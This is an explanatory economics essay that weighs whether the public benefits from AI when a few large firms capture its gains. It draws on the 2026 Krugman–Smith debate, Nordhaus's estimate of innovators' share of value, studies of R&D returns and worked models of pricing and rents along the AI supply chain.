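# Does a transformative technology benefit the public when large firms capture its gains?

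## The question and the terms it uses

Some technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, have spread into almost every kind of production, and many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do the same. A few large firms often supply such a technology and profit most from it. Other people are affected as buyers of what it helps to make, workers whose jobs it changes, shareholders or taxpayers. Economists disagree about how much the public gains in such cases, partly because different writers use words such as "benefit" and "capture" to mean different things.

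### The dispute over the AI boom

The question became a public dispute in the United States in the autumn of 2026. A Wall Street Journal poll that September found that only 28 per cent of Americans favoured letting AI go ahead at full speed. In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) cited the poll and explained it in economic terms, arguing that AI is a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" and that hardly any of its benefits reach ordinary people.

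Krugman's case rests mostly on jobs. He argues that companies have never before spent so much while creating so little employment. Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, need few staff once they open. Employment in the official category that includes them has fallen since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Construction creates little work for the amount spent, because roughly two-thirds of the cost of a large AI campus goes on computing equipment, most of which the United States imports. He also argues that the boom has helped push up interest rates for everybody else.

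Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, replied on 5 October in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026). He called Krugman's view "basically wrong", but allowed that nobody yet knows how AI will affect the distribution of income in the long run and that ordinary Americans could be gaining more than they are. On jobs, Smith objects that Krugman counts construction spending instead of construction workers. The number of construction workers and their share of the workforce have both risen since late 2022, even though the government was deporting workers from an industry in which 13 per cent are undocumented. The trades that build data centres have gained most, and construction workers' real wages have risen since the middle of 2022. Smith adds that Krugman has basically ignored the boom's fiscal, macroeconomic and consumer benefits. He had written about the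 macroeconomic benefit in August, in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, warning that a ban would cut off the main source of US growth, eliminate jobs and shrink retirement savings.

Smith is right to measure jobs by counting workers. But a count that starts in late 2022 includes part of an earlier construction boom, which Krugman credits to the Biden administration's support for clean energy, so the rise does not isolate the effect of AI.

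Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, independently estimated the macroeconomic benefit by running the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and the equipment inside them was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. This extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, mainly because imports supplied three-quarters of it, by Furman's assumption. When the rise in share prices that came with the boom is included, the effect is about 0.6 per cent of GDP, and the unemployment rate is about 0.3 percentage points lower. Furman cautions that this is one model and not the definitive truth. If it is roughly right, the macroeconomic benefit that Smith has in mind exists but is small compared with the spending, and about half of it would disappear if share prices fell back.

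Krugman argued in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) that near full employment, heavy borrowing by AI companies raises interest rates until other borrowers give up their projects, which economists call crowding out. Because foreign capital paid for much of the computing boom of the 1990s, that boom did not crowd out other investment, which also rose.

A few days later, *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026) estimated the consequence for workers. A representative AI training campus costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running. The average US worker uses about $700,000 of fixed capital, so the same money spent elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Applying this comparison to the data-centre spending forecast through 2032, Krugman estimates that the capital will support roughly ten million fewer jobs than it otherwise would have. He expects this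 to weaken demand for labour and therefore lower wages, not to leave ten million more people unemployed.

The calculation assumes that every dollar spent on data centres displaces a dollar of investment elsewhere. Furman's figures suggest that the displacement is smaller. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell by 0.7 points, from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, while data-centre spending was 1.3 points above trend. The comparison is rough because the two figures have different baselines, and AI may not have caused the whole drop. Still, business investment as a whole has reached its highest share of GDP since 1982, which is hard to reconcile with full displacement.

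Nearly all of this evidence concerns building AI. A country may gain little from building a technology but a great deal from using it, as a country that imports all its tractors does. The effects of using AI are so far hard to find in national statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judge that AI has so far had a small effect on productivity and a small, mixed effect on the labour market. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026. Construction jobs and interest rates in one autumn therefore cannot show whether the public gains from AI in the long run. That depends on what kind of technology AI is and who receives the value once people use it.

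### General-purpose technologies and their diffusion

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed that a few key technologies drive whole eras of growth, and named them general-purpose technologies. Steam engines and electric motors were their examples from the past, semiconductors and computers their examples from the present. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, give such a technology three marks:

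- *Pervasiveness.* Many industries use it as an input.
- *Potential for improvement.* Its makers can go on making it better for a long time.
- *Innovational complementarities.* When the technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive, so those industries invent more.

A technology can be useful everywhere and still lack some of these marks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example. As workplaces installed bulbs, people saw better and had fewer accidents, and output per hour rose. Once nearly every workplace had them, output per hour stayed at its higher level but grew no faster than it had before the bulbs. The dynamo, which generates electric current, had a longer effect. It let manufacturers abandon the belts that had carried power from a central engine and lay out their factories differently,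 and each such invention raised productivity further. Improvements in the core technology kept the process going.

By these tests, Baily and colleagues class generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, as a general-purpose technology, and Carollo and colleagues agree. This classification is a reason to expect a long series of gains, but it doesn't establish how large they will be or when they will arrive. Baily and colleagues stress that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

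Diffusion means the spread of a technology, both in how many people or firms use it and in how intensively they use it. A firm whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot a question counts as a user, and so does a firm that has reorganised its accounts department around AI. Carollo and colleagues find that AI adoption is growing fast among both consumers and businesses, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) treat electricity and information technology as perhaps the two most important general purpose technologies so far, and find that electricity was adopted more broadly.

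Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also argued that if the makers and users of a general-purpose technology deal with each other only as arm's-length buyers and sellers, both sides will innovate ["too little, too late"](S5).

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's result follows because each side pays for its own research, while part of the benefit goes to the other. A maker that keeps almost none of the value it creates has little reason to improve its product. The public can therefore lose when firms capture too little of the value, as well as when they capture too much.

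### Surplus, rent and capture

The surplus from a technology is the value it creates above the cost of providing it. Suppose a translator would pay at most 50 a month for an AI service that costs the provider 5 and is priced at 20. The surplus is 45. The translator's share, called consumer surplus, is 30, the most she would have paid minus what she did pay. The provider keeps the other 15.

Whether that 15 is rent depends on what the cost of 5 includes. Rent is income above the normal, risk-adjusted return needed to keep capital or labour in its present use. If investors can earn 8 per cent on other ventures of similar risk, a company that puts 1,000 into a data centre needs a profit of 80 to make the investment worthwhile. If it makes 120, 40 of that is rent. Large profits alone therefore do not prove large rents, especially in an industry that, by Furman's figures, is spending about $840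 billion a year on data centres and their equipment. Rising share prices are even weaker evidence, because they reflect expected profits, which may never arrive. Workers can earn rents too, for example when a company pays a scarce engineer far more than it would take to keep her.

A firm captures part of a surplus when it keeps that part as rent. The common complaint that large firms capture the gains from a technology can mean that the firms that *make* it charge so much that their customers gain little, or that the firms that *use* it cut their costs without cutting their prices. Suppose an AI company sells its model at cost to an insurer with no serious rivals. The insurer settles claims more cheaply but keeps the saving instead of lowering its premiums. Policyholders gain nothing, even though the AI company has captured none of the surplus. With competing insurers and a single AI company,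 premiums could fall in line with insurers' costs, but those costs might fall only slightly because the AI company's fee would take most of the saving.

Evidence about makers therefore does not settle the question for adopters. For example, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only a few per cent of the value of their innovations, but we cannot infer from this what a dominant insurer would do with cheap AI.

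Suppliers such as chip manufacturers can also capture rent, and so can the owners of scarce inputs such as electricity or land with a grid connection. Smith defends data centres but takes this last possibility seriously. In the August Noahpinion post, he describes a future in which AI is so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford fuel, electricity or even food. This would hurt even people who never used AI. He proposes redistributing the income from AI or reserving enough natural resources for human use.

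### A large share, a large amount, a net gain

Writers who say that a technology benefits the public may mean that the public receives a large *share* of the surplus, that it receives a large *amount* of surplus, or that it is *better off* after its losses are subtracted.

A group of competing firms sells 100 units of a product at a price of 10, and each unit costs 10 to make. A new technology lowers the unit cost to 4, saving 600 in total. Displaced workers lose 200 in total. For simplicity, sales stay at 100 units. The new price then determines how the saving is divided between the firms and their customers.

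| New price | Buyers gain | Firms gain | Workers lose | Buyers and workers together | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 300 | 300 | 200 | +100 | +400 |
| 8 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 0 | +400 |
| 9 | 100 | 500 | 200 | −100 | +400 |

The technology adds 400 to total income, net of the workers' losses, at every price in the table. Buyers and workers together gain at a price of 7, break even at 8 and lose at 9. At 8, buyers receive a third of the 600 cost saving, which equals the workers' losses of 200. In general, the two groups together gain only if the amount of the saving that reaches buyers is larger than the workers' losses.

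The public can receive a small share of the gains and still be better off overall. Suppose the firms sell 1,000 units instead of 100, at a price of 9, and workers still lose 200. Buyers still receive only a sixth of the saving, but that now amounts to 1,000, so buyers and workers together gain 800.

Buyers can also receive a large share of the gains while the public loses overall. In the 100-unit example, the firms could save the same 600 by cutting 900 from their wage bill and spending 300 on machines. If the displaced workers find other jobs that pay 200 in total, they lose 700. Even if the price falls to 4, which gives buyers the entire saving, buyers and workers together are 100 worse off.

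In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) analyse card transactions by 174 million US consumers. They conclude that competition among AI providers will let consumers keep a large share of the surplus from these services, unless the models come to differ much more in quality. But only about 2.9 per cent of US consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, so a large share could still be a modest amount, at least for now. It also doesn't measure what the same people gain or lose at work.

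Adding buyers and workers together in the example hides who bears the loss. A gain of 300 may be a few coins each for thousands of buyers, while a loss of 200 falls on a handful of households. Firms also belong to people, so some of their gains can return to buyers and workers. At a price of 9, the combined loss of 100 to buyers and workers would disappear if they received a fifth of the firms' 500 as dividends or as public services funded by a tax on profits. If every household owned an equal share of every firm, capture would matter much less than it does.

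### The optimistic argument

The case for expecting the public to gain, even where large firms profit most, has four premises:

1. The total gain is large. Once the technology has diffused, it creates a surplus that is large beside the economy as a whole.
2. Firms cannot keep it all. Makers, suppliers, adopters and owners of scarce inputs together capture less than the whole surplus.
3. The rest reaches people who can use it, through lower prices, better products or services that cost them nothing.
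4. What those people lose as workers or citizens is smaller than what they gain.

Write *S* for the surplus, *k* for the fraction that firms and owners of scarce inputs capture, *a* for the fraction of the remainder that reaches the people in question, and *L* for their losses. Leaving dividends and taxes aside, the argument succeeds when

(1 − *k*) × *a* × *S* > *L*.

At a price of 7 in the example, *S* is 600, *k* is one half, *a* is 1 and *L* is 200, so the gain at home is 300, compared with an *L* of 200. If four in ten of the units go to buyers abroad, *a* falls to 0.6 and the gain at home falls to 180, which is below *L*. The country's buyers and workers then lose, although the technology, the price and the firms' profits have not changed.

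The premise about firms is true even if they capture 99 per cent of a surplus, since they have not kept it all. The inequality shows that the argument also needs the remainder to outweigh the losses, which include more than wages. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), Krugman argues that existing inequality will magnify the harm AI does to politics and society as well as to incomes. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he links a falling labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, to the political power of the very rich. Political and social losses have no market price, which makes *L* the hardest of the four quantities to measure.

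Each premise needs its own test, because evidence for one does not support the others. For example, a price war among AI companies would be good evidence that makers cannot keep the whole surplus, but it would not be evidence about wages.

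## How much of an innovation's value its makers keep

The optimistic argument requires that firms keep only part of the surplus from a technology. The best-known evidence that they do is Nordhaus's estimate, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), that US innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value that innovation created between 1948 and 2001. The estimate depends on a short model, a set of regressions and an assumption about how quickly innovators lose their advantage. All three affect how far it applies to a technology that a few large firms supply.

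### A model of innovators' profits

Nordhaus starts with a competitive industry in which every firm uses the same technique, so the price equals the unit cost, *C*₀. One firm then finds a cheaper technique with a unit cost of *C*₁. How much of the saving it can keep depends on its patents, its trade secrets and its head start. Nordhaus sums these up in one number, α, the appropriability ratio: the fraction of the cost saving that the innovator keeps at first. For a small innovation, the new price is

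*P*₁ = *C*₁ + α(*C*₀ − *C*₁).

Suppose the unit cost falls from 10 to 9, the industry sells 100 units, and α, the share of the saving that the innovator keeps, is 7 per cent. The price falls to 9.07. The innovation saves 100 in total, of which buyers receive 93 and the innovator 7. If α were 1, the price would stay at 10 and buyers would gain nothing. If α were zero, as it is for improvements that anybody can use, such as better weather forecasts, the price would fall to 9.

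Nordhaus calls the innovator's 7 a Schumpeterian profit, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who made innovation central to the theory of economic growth. It is a rent because it excludes the normal return on the money spent on innovating.

This rent shrinks over time because patents expire, rivals imitate the technique and somebody finds a better one. Nordhaus assumes that it shrinks at a constant rate, λ, so that after θ years the innovator keeps a fraction αe^(−λθ) of the saving. If λ is 20 per cent a year, the innovator's 7 falls to about 2.6 after five years and to less than 1 after ten, while the price falls towards 9.

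In most industries innovation is continuous, and new rents arrive as old ones fade. If productivity grows at a constant rate *h*, the extra profit settles at a constant fraction of costs:

profit margin = α*h* / (λ − *h*).

Faster innovation raises innovators' profit margin, and faster copying lowers it. If innovators initially keep 7 per cent of the gains from an innovation, that share shrinks by 20 per cent a year, and productivity grows by 1.4 per cent a year, the margin is only about half a per cent of costs.

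### The estimate for the United States

Nordhaus estimated α from official data on US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He measured their profit margin as all income from property divided by total costs, and regressed it on the growth of multifactor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If firms keep much of what innovation saves, their margins should be higher when productivity grows faster. Margins were only slightly higher, with one extra percentage point of productivity growth going with a margin about 0.4 points higher in the simplest version of the regression.

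Nordhaus estimated α, the share of an innovation's value that its makers keep, in eight ways, using annual figures or ten-year averages, levels or changes, and a linear or non-linear equation. The estimates ranged from 5.9 to 10.4 per cent, and he took 7 per cent as his central figure.

Nordhaus set λ at 20 per cent a year rather than estimating it, a figure that fits the evidence on how long firms keep renewing their patents. He also tried an equation that tracks how margins build up and fade from year to year, but it produced impossible results, including negative rates of decay. He attributed these results to the business cycle, which moves profits and productivity together whether or not anyone has innovated.

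The estimate of α (appropriability) depends on the value chosen for λ (the speed of copying), because the regressions mostly identify the ratio of the two. When *h* is small, the margin is roughly (α/λ) × *h*, so high appropriability with fast copying can produce the same slope as low appropriability with slow copying. In the simplest version, α is 3.9 per cent when λ is 10 per cent, 7.8 per cent when λ is 20 per cent and 15.7 per cent when λ is 40 per cent.

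Nordhaus then added up each side's gains over time, discounting future gains at 10 per cent a year and assuming 3 per cent annual economic growth. Innovators kept 2.2 per cent of the total present value, with estimates ranging from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent. Their rents made up 3.8 per cent of corporate profits and added only 0.19 percentage points to the annual return on capital.

Nordhaus writes about innovators, but his data cover the profits of almost all businesses, including those that only adopted other firms' inventions. If companies that bought computers had generally kept the savings, profit margins would have risen more as productivity grew. His estimate is therefore some evidence about adopters as a group, but not about any single dominant firm.

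### Why the share is so small

A simplified formula, which Nordhaus does not use, shows what drives the result. Suppose that an innovation saves 1 a year for ever. At a discount rate of *r*, this stream is worth 1/*r* today. The innovator's part starts at α and shrinks at the rate λ, so it is worth α/(*r* + λ). Dividing the second by the first gives the innovator's share:

α*r* / (*r* + λ).

With α at 7 per cent, λ at 20 per cent and *r* at 10 per cent, the innovator's share is 2.3 per cent, close to Nordhaus's figure. The innovator starts with 7 per cent of the annual saving, and copying then removes two-thirds of the value of that income.

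The same formula shows what would overturn the result. These calculations are illustrative and assume a 10 per cent discount rate. They are not estimates for any actual industry.

| Fraction kept at first (α) | Decay of 20% a year | Decay of 10% a year | Decay of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

If a maker keeps half the saving at first and loses its advantage at only 5 per cent a year, it ends up with a third of the total value, about fourteen times as much as in Nordhaus's central case. Strong patents could let a maker keep this much, and so could having customers who find it hard to switch suppliers, as some AI suppliers might.

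The share also depends on what would have happened without the innovator. In the formula, the innovator's contribution is a saving that lasts for ever. If rivals would have found the same technique five years later, the innovator contributed only five years of savings, and with Nordhaus's values of α and λ, its rents are worth about 6 per cent of that contribution.

Nordhaus concludes from his regressions that the average US innovation could not have been as profitable as the one whose makers keep a third of its value. That case combines an α of 50 per cent with a λ of 5 per cent, which implies that a lasting extra point of productivity growth would raise profit margins by at least ten points. He found a rise of about half a point at most.

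But his regressions treat each year as if margins had already adjusted fully to that year's productivity growth. In his model, a one-year burst of growth at first raises the margin by only α times the burst, because profits from earlier innovations have not changed. If most of the annual variation in productivity growth consists of such bursts, the slope of 0.39 is closer to α. With λ still at 20 per cent, an α of 39 per cent would give innovators about 13 per cent of the value.

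This estimate is probably too high. The business cycle makes the annual slope steeper than innovation alone would. Ten-year averages reduce both problems, and they raised the slope only to 0.52. But the true average could well be above Nordhaus's upper figure of 3.3 per cent.

### What the 2.2 per cent leaves out

Society has to pay for the research behind an innovation, including a normal return to whoever finances it, but Nordhaus's estimate excludes these costs by definition. Some readers have nevertheless taken the estimate as the full price society pays for innovation. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004), for example, quotes the economist Don Boudreaux, who inferred that society pays "a paltry $2.20" for every $100 of benefit.

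*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) estimates how much a country would lose if it stopped all innovation for one year and then resumed where it left off. The United States would save a year's spending on research and development (R&D), about 2.7 per cent of GDP. But every later advance would arrive a year late, so income would be about 1.8 per cent lower in every future year. At a 5 per cent discount rate, that loss is worth 36 per cent of a year's GDP (1.8 divided by 0.05). Each dollar of R&D therefore brings benefits worth $13.30 (36 divided by 2.7).

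At Nordhaus's discount rate of 10 per cent, the ratio is 6.7 to 1, so research costs about 15 per cent of the value it creates. That is several times the innovators' rents of 2.2 per cent. The research cost doesn't count as capture, but buyers and taxpayers have to cover it, so the total they pay for innovation includes both.

Jones and Summers calculate how far various corrections would lower their ratio of 13.3:

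- If benefits arrive ten years after the research, the ratio is 8.1.
- If new ideas are useful only once firms have built them into new machines and buildings, the cost of those investments belongs in the calculation too, and the ratio falls to between 4.0 and 5.3.
- If workers produce some of the gains simply by learning on the job, without any investment, the ratio falls in proportion.

Other omissions lead to underestimates of the gain. GDP misses much of the value of better health, for instance, and the benefits that reach other countries. The total gain from innovation therefore looks large even on cautious assumptions, which supports the first premise of the optimistic argument. But the total reveals little about who receives the gain, because GDP includes firms' profits as well as everyone else's income.

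The share of value that innovators keep also varies widely around the average. Nordhaus observed that pharmaceutical companies seem to capture a substantial fraction of the value of new drugs while their patents last. In farming, productivity rose very quickly, but neither farmers nor equipment makers became especially profitable. When a few firms control a technology, the share they keep may be closer to that of drug companies than to the average.

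The other 97.8 per cent is what remains after Nordhaus subtracts innovators' profits. Econlib's *The Problem with Nordhaus* assigns all of it to "the general public", and Nordhaus also writes that most of the benefits go to consumers. His model includes only producers and their customers, and it holds the cost of inputs constant. It leaves out workers who lose well-paid jobs. Any rent that a software company pays to a scarce engineer counts as a cost and lowers the measured profit. Foreign customers also count as consumers, although their gains don't benefit Americans.

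Nordhaus's estimate is therefore evidence that *k*, the fraction of the value captured in the optimistic argument's inequality, is small on average. It doesn't show how much of the rest reaches the people in question or how much they lose.

### Technology companies before and after 2001

Nordhaus used his estimate to judge the stock-market boom of the late 1990s, when investors expected computing, software and communications companies to make enormous profits. He imagined a $10 trillion economy in which these companies supplied 5 per cent of output and their productivity growth rose to 15 per cent a year. If the companies could keep 90 per cent of the resulting surplus, their market value should have risen by about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 7 per cent, it should have risen by about $410 billion.

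These figures are orders of magnitude at best. In a footnote to the same calculation, the companies keep half the surplus, not 90 per cent. If half was worth $5.8 trillion, 7 per cent would be worth about $800 billion. With either share, investors had paid for profits many times larger than past experience justified. In a revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) blamed the bubble on a mistake he named after alchemists. Someone who learned to turn lead into gold might expect to become immensely rich, but gold would soon be as cheap as lead.

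Nordhaus expected new-economy profits to fade especially fast, because information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. His example was the encyclopedia, which had once required a major publishing effort but by then was free to read online. Share prices did collapse after 2000, but several US technology companies have since each reached a market value of more than $1 trillion, over twice the $410 billion that Nordhaus thought reasonable for the whole sector's acceleration.

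The two numbers measure different things, so comparing them does not refute his argument. The US economy is now about three times as large in dollars as the one in his example, and adjusting for that alone would raise $410 billion to roughly $1.2 trillion. A company's market value also includes the normal return on everything investors have put into it. If a company worth $2 trillion would cost $600 billion to rebuild, including its buildings, software and research, then at most $1.4 trillion of its value represents expected rents.

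Even those rents cannot all be compared with the boom of the 1990s. They include returns on every innovation the company has made since, such as smartphones or cloud computing, and on those investors expect it to make in future. They also include profits from its many customers abroad. Investors may be as wrong about future profits as they were in 2000.

A large rent may also be a small share of a much larger gain. Suppose the expected rents of US technology companies are worth a third of a year's GDP. Jones and Summers, in their baseline, value each year of innovation at 36 per cent of GDP, so twenty years are worth about seven times GDP, and the rents are roughly 5 per cent of the total. But if digital technology produced only a quarter of that total, the companies would be keeping nearly a fifth of the value of digital innovation. The one-third and the one-quarter are hypothetical, but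 the example shows how Nordhaus could be right about the average and badly wrong about the largest technology companies.

He had a sound reason for expecting rents to vanish, but it applies better to some products than others. Copying an encyclopedia article costs almost nothing, but it is much harder to copy an advanced chip, or a search engine along with its users and advertisers. For products that are hard to copy, λ could be far below 20 per cent a year.

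### Private and social returns to research

Other economists compare what R&D earns for the firm that pays for it, its private return, with what it adds to the whole economy, its social return. The comparison is difficult because one firm's research affects other firms in two opposite ways. Some learn from it and become more productive, which economists call a technology spillover, while others lose customers to the improved product.

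Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects with data on US companies. Two firms that patent in the same fields are likely to learn from each other, while two firms that sell in the same markets are likely to take each other's customers. Many pairs of firms are close in one respect and distant in the other, so the three economists could estimate each effect separately. To make sure that research was causing the changes, they used differences in R&D caused by changes in federal and state tax incentives. They found that spillovers outweighed lost customers, and that the social return was at least twice the private return.

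Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied the method to data up to 2015. Their study is the closest to an update of Nordhaus for the years after 2001, although it measures something different. They estimated the social return on additional R&D at 57.7 per cent and the private return at 13.6 per cent, compared with 55.0 and 20.7 per cent in the earlier study.

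They also traced both returns over time, using national figures for R&D. Between 1985 and 2015, the private return rose from about 15 to 18 per cent, while the social return fell from about 64 to 61 per cent. Lucking and colleagues consider both broadly stable. If innovating firms had started keeping a much larger share of the value during the first two decades of the internet, the private return should have risen much more relative to the social return. But the data end before the AI boom and describe listed companies in general, not the few largest in particular.

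On these figures, an innovating firm receives almost a quarter of the social return. This is consistent with Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent because the private return here includes the normal return on R&D, which Nordhaus leaves out. The social return adds up firms' output, so it can miss benefits to buyers that don't show up in firms' sales.

Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, argues that this method overstates the private return because it credits innovators with the output that their rivals lose. A firm that takes over a rival's sales must also pay for the workers and materials to produce them, and usually has to cut its price to attract the customers. If its output already maximised profit, a little extra output adds almost nothing to that profit. Using Bloom and colleagues' spillover estimates but correcting the accounting, Okumura finds that the social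 return to patenting firms' R&D is 6.24 times the private return, compared with 2.62 times under the older accounting for the same economy.

Okumura's paper also explains how an innovation can be profitable and still do some harm. Large firms tend to charge prices further above their costs than small firms do, so a worker who earns the same wage at either produces output that buyers value more at the large firm. When a small firm innovates and expands, it draws workers away from its larger rivals, and the loss of that more valuable output offsets part of the benefit of the small firm's lower costs.

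The immediate social return on nearly all R&D by firms with less than 5 per cent of their market would fall short of its cost to society if there were no spillovers. Once spillovers are included, the return exceeds the cost for almost all R&D by the firms that generate them. The public's gain from small firms' research therefore depends heavily on other firms being able to learn from it. By the same reasoning, a company of any size that kept its methods secret would keep more of the value and leave the public with less.

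### Mainframe computers in financial services

Nordhaus and the studies of R&D average over thousands of innovations. Bresnahan's *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance* (1986) instead studies the use of one technology, mainframe computers, in banking, finance and insurance. The case is useful because one company, IBM, was so prominent among the makers. Greenstein's *From Superminis to Supercomputers* (1996) reports that IBM's System/360 and its replacement, the System/370, were each the most popular computer system in the United States in their day.

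Nobody had a good measure of what banks and insurers produce, so Bresnahan inferred the benefits of computers from those industries' demand for them. The growth in purchases as the price falls shows how much buyers were willing to pay for each additional machine. Adding up the differences between those amounts and the actual price gives the total gain.

Bresnahan found a very large gain that computer manufacturers did not capture. This is direct evidence that a dominant maker's customers can receive much of the value of its technology. Greenstein argues that buyers also gained from computers' new capabilities, such as searching a large database in real time, so the estimate may leave out some of the gain if it relies on falling prices alone.

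But the buyers were financial companies, not households, so their demand measures what a computer was worth to the companies. As with the insurer's premiums, whether account holders got lower charges or better service depended on how hard banks had to compete for them.

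## When competition passes the gains to buyers

Pass-through is the share of a cost reduction that reaches buyers as a lower price. If a bank's cost per account falls by 10 and its charge falls by 6, pass-through is 60 per cent. Pass-through depends mostly on how many firms can use the cheaper technique and how easily their customers can leave.

### One market under different sellers

Suppose 100 people might buy a service. The person who values it most would pay almost 100 for it, the next about 99, and so on down to nearly nothing. At a price of *P*, the number who buy is *Q* = 100 − *P*. Each unit costs 20 to supply, including a normal return on capital.

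When several firms sell an identical service, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others, which pushes the price down to 20. Eighty people then buy. Their gains range from 80, for the buyer who values the service most, down to zero, so consumer surplus is ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200, and the sellers earn no rent.

A monopolist that charges everyone the same price *P* earns (*P* − 20) × (100 − *P*), which is largest at a price of 60. At that price, 40 people buy, the monopolist earns 1,600 and buyers keep 800. Nobody gets the remaining 800, because another 40 people don't buy the service even though they would have paid more than it costs to supply.

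If the monopolist knew the most each person would pay, it could charge each of them that amount, which economists call perfect price discrimination. It would sell to all 80 people who value the service above its cost. The total gain would be 3,200, the same as under competition, but the monopolist would keep all of it.

Markets with a few large firms fall in between. In a standard model from the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to supply, taking its rivals' output as given. Three such firms would charge 40.

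| Sellers | Price | Units sold | Buyers keep | Sellers keep | Nobody gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing firms | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Three Cournot rivals | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Monopolist, one price | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Monopolist, a price for each buyer | 20 to 100 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |

If every firm's cost then fell by 10, many competing firms would cut the price by 10, the three rivals by 7.5 and the single-price monopolist by 5. The monopolist passes on half because the demand line is straight. If the line were curved, the monopolist might pass on more or less than half.

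No seller knows the most that every customer would pay, but many sort their customers roughly. Suppose the monopolist can charge its keenest customers one price and the rest another. Its most profitable prices are about 73 for the keenest 27 people and about 47 for the next 27. Its profit rises from 1,600 to about 2,130, while consumer surplus falls from 800 to about 710. Some buyers still gain, including people who could not afford the service at 60.

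AI companies sort their customers in a similar way, with free, cheap and expensive plans. So far this has earned them little from households. Egan and colleagues find that nearly all paying consumers are on plans of $30 a month or less.

### A cheaper technique that only one firm has

A new technique usually starts with one firm. Suppose every firm's unit cost was originally 40, so competition held the price at 40, 60 people bought and consumer surplus was 1,800. One firm's cost now falls to 20. Without rivals it would charge 60, but they can still sell at 40, so it charges 40, or slightly less, and serves the whole market. It earns 20 on each of 60 units, or 1,200, and buyers gain nothing because the price has barely moved.

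At first the innovator keeps the entire saving, so α in Nordhaus's terms is 1. Buyers gain when rivals copy the technique and the price falls to 20. Consumer surplus then rises by 1,400, of which 1,200 previously went to the innovator and 200 goes to the 20 people who can now afford the service.

A delay in copying greatly reduces the value of the gain. If these amounts are annual and the discount rate is 10 per cent, a permanent gain of 1,400 a year is worth 14,000 today when copying is immediate, about 8,700 when it takes five years and about 2,100 when it takes twenty.

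The result changes if the old technique was very expensive. At an old cost of 70, only 30 people bought, and their surplus was 450. When one firm's cost falls to 20, its most profitable price is 60, which is below the 70 its rivals must charge. At that price it earns 1,600, and consumer surplus rises to 800. Economists call this a drastic innovation, a distinction that goes back to Kenneth Arrow. Buyers gain at once, even from a monopolist, although the price falls by only 10 when the cost falls by 50.

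An innovation is drastic in this market when (100 + new cost) / 2 is less than the old cost. At an old cost of 40, no improvement could be drastic, because even a monopolist with no costs would want to charge 50. Buyers are therefore more likely to gain before imitators arrive if the old service was so expensive that most people went without it. If AI allowed one company to give legal advice for a tiny fraction of a lawyer's fee, that company would probably choose to charge less than lawyers do. If AI only made a cheap service slightly cheaper, buyers would have to wait for imitators to bring the price down.

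### Rents along the AI supply chain

A chatbot's answer depends on at least five layers of companies. The first makes chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones. NVIDIA designs most of the processors used for AI, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their memory. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with this equipment and rent it out. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and run models on it, and other firms use the models to build applications, such as programs that draft contracts.

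Competition in one layer may do little for the final buyer. Suppose that in the same market, the whole cost of 20 comes from making the chips that each unit of service needs. The table shows what happens when one company controls chips, models or both, and each company sets its own price.

| Competition in | Final price | Buyers keep | Chip supplier's rent | Model developer's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
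| Chips and models | 20 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Models only | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Neither | 80 | 200 | 800 | 400 |

When a monopolist supplies the chips, even the fiercest competition between developers leaves buyers with 800, the same as under a single monopolist. Developers pay 60 and pass all of it on to buyers. A second monopolist would leave buyers with even less, because each company adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result.

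In May 2026 Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argued that the AI industry looks much like the middle row. Their first thesis is that competition between model developers will stay intense. Their second is that the suppliers above them are concentrated and powerful, and will probably remain so. (Their third, that intelligence is not what holds most organisations back, concerns the users of AI.)

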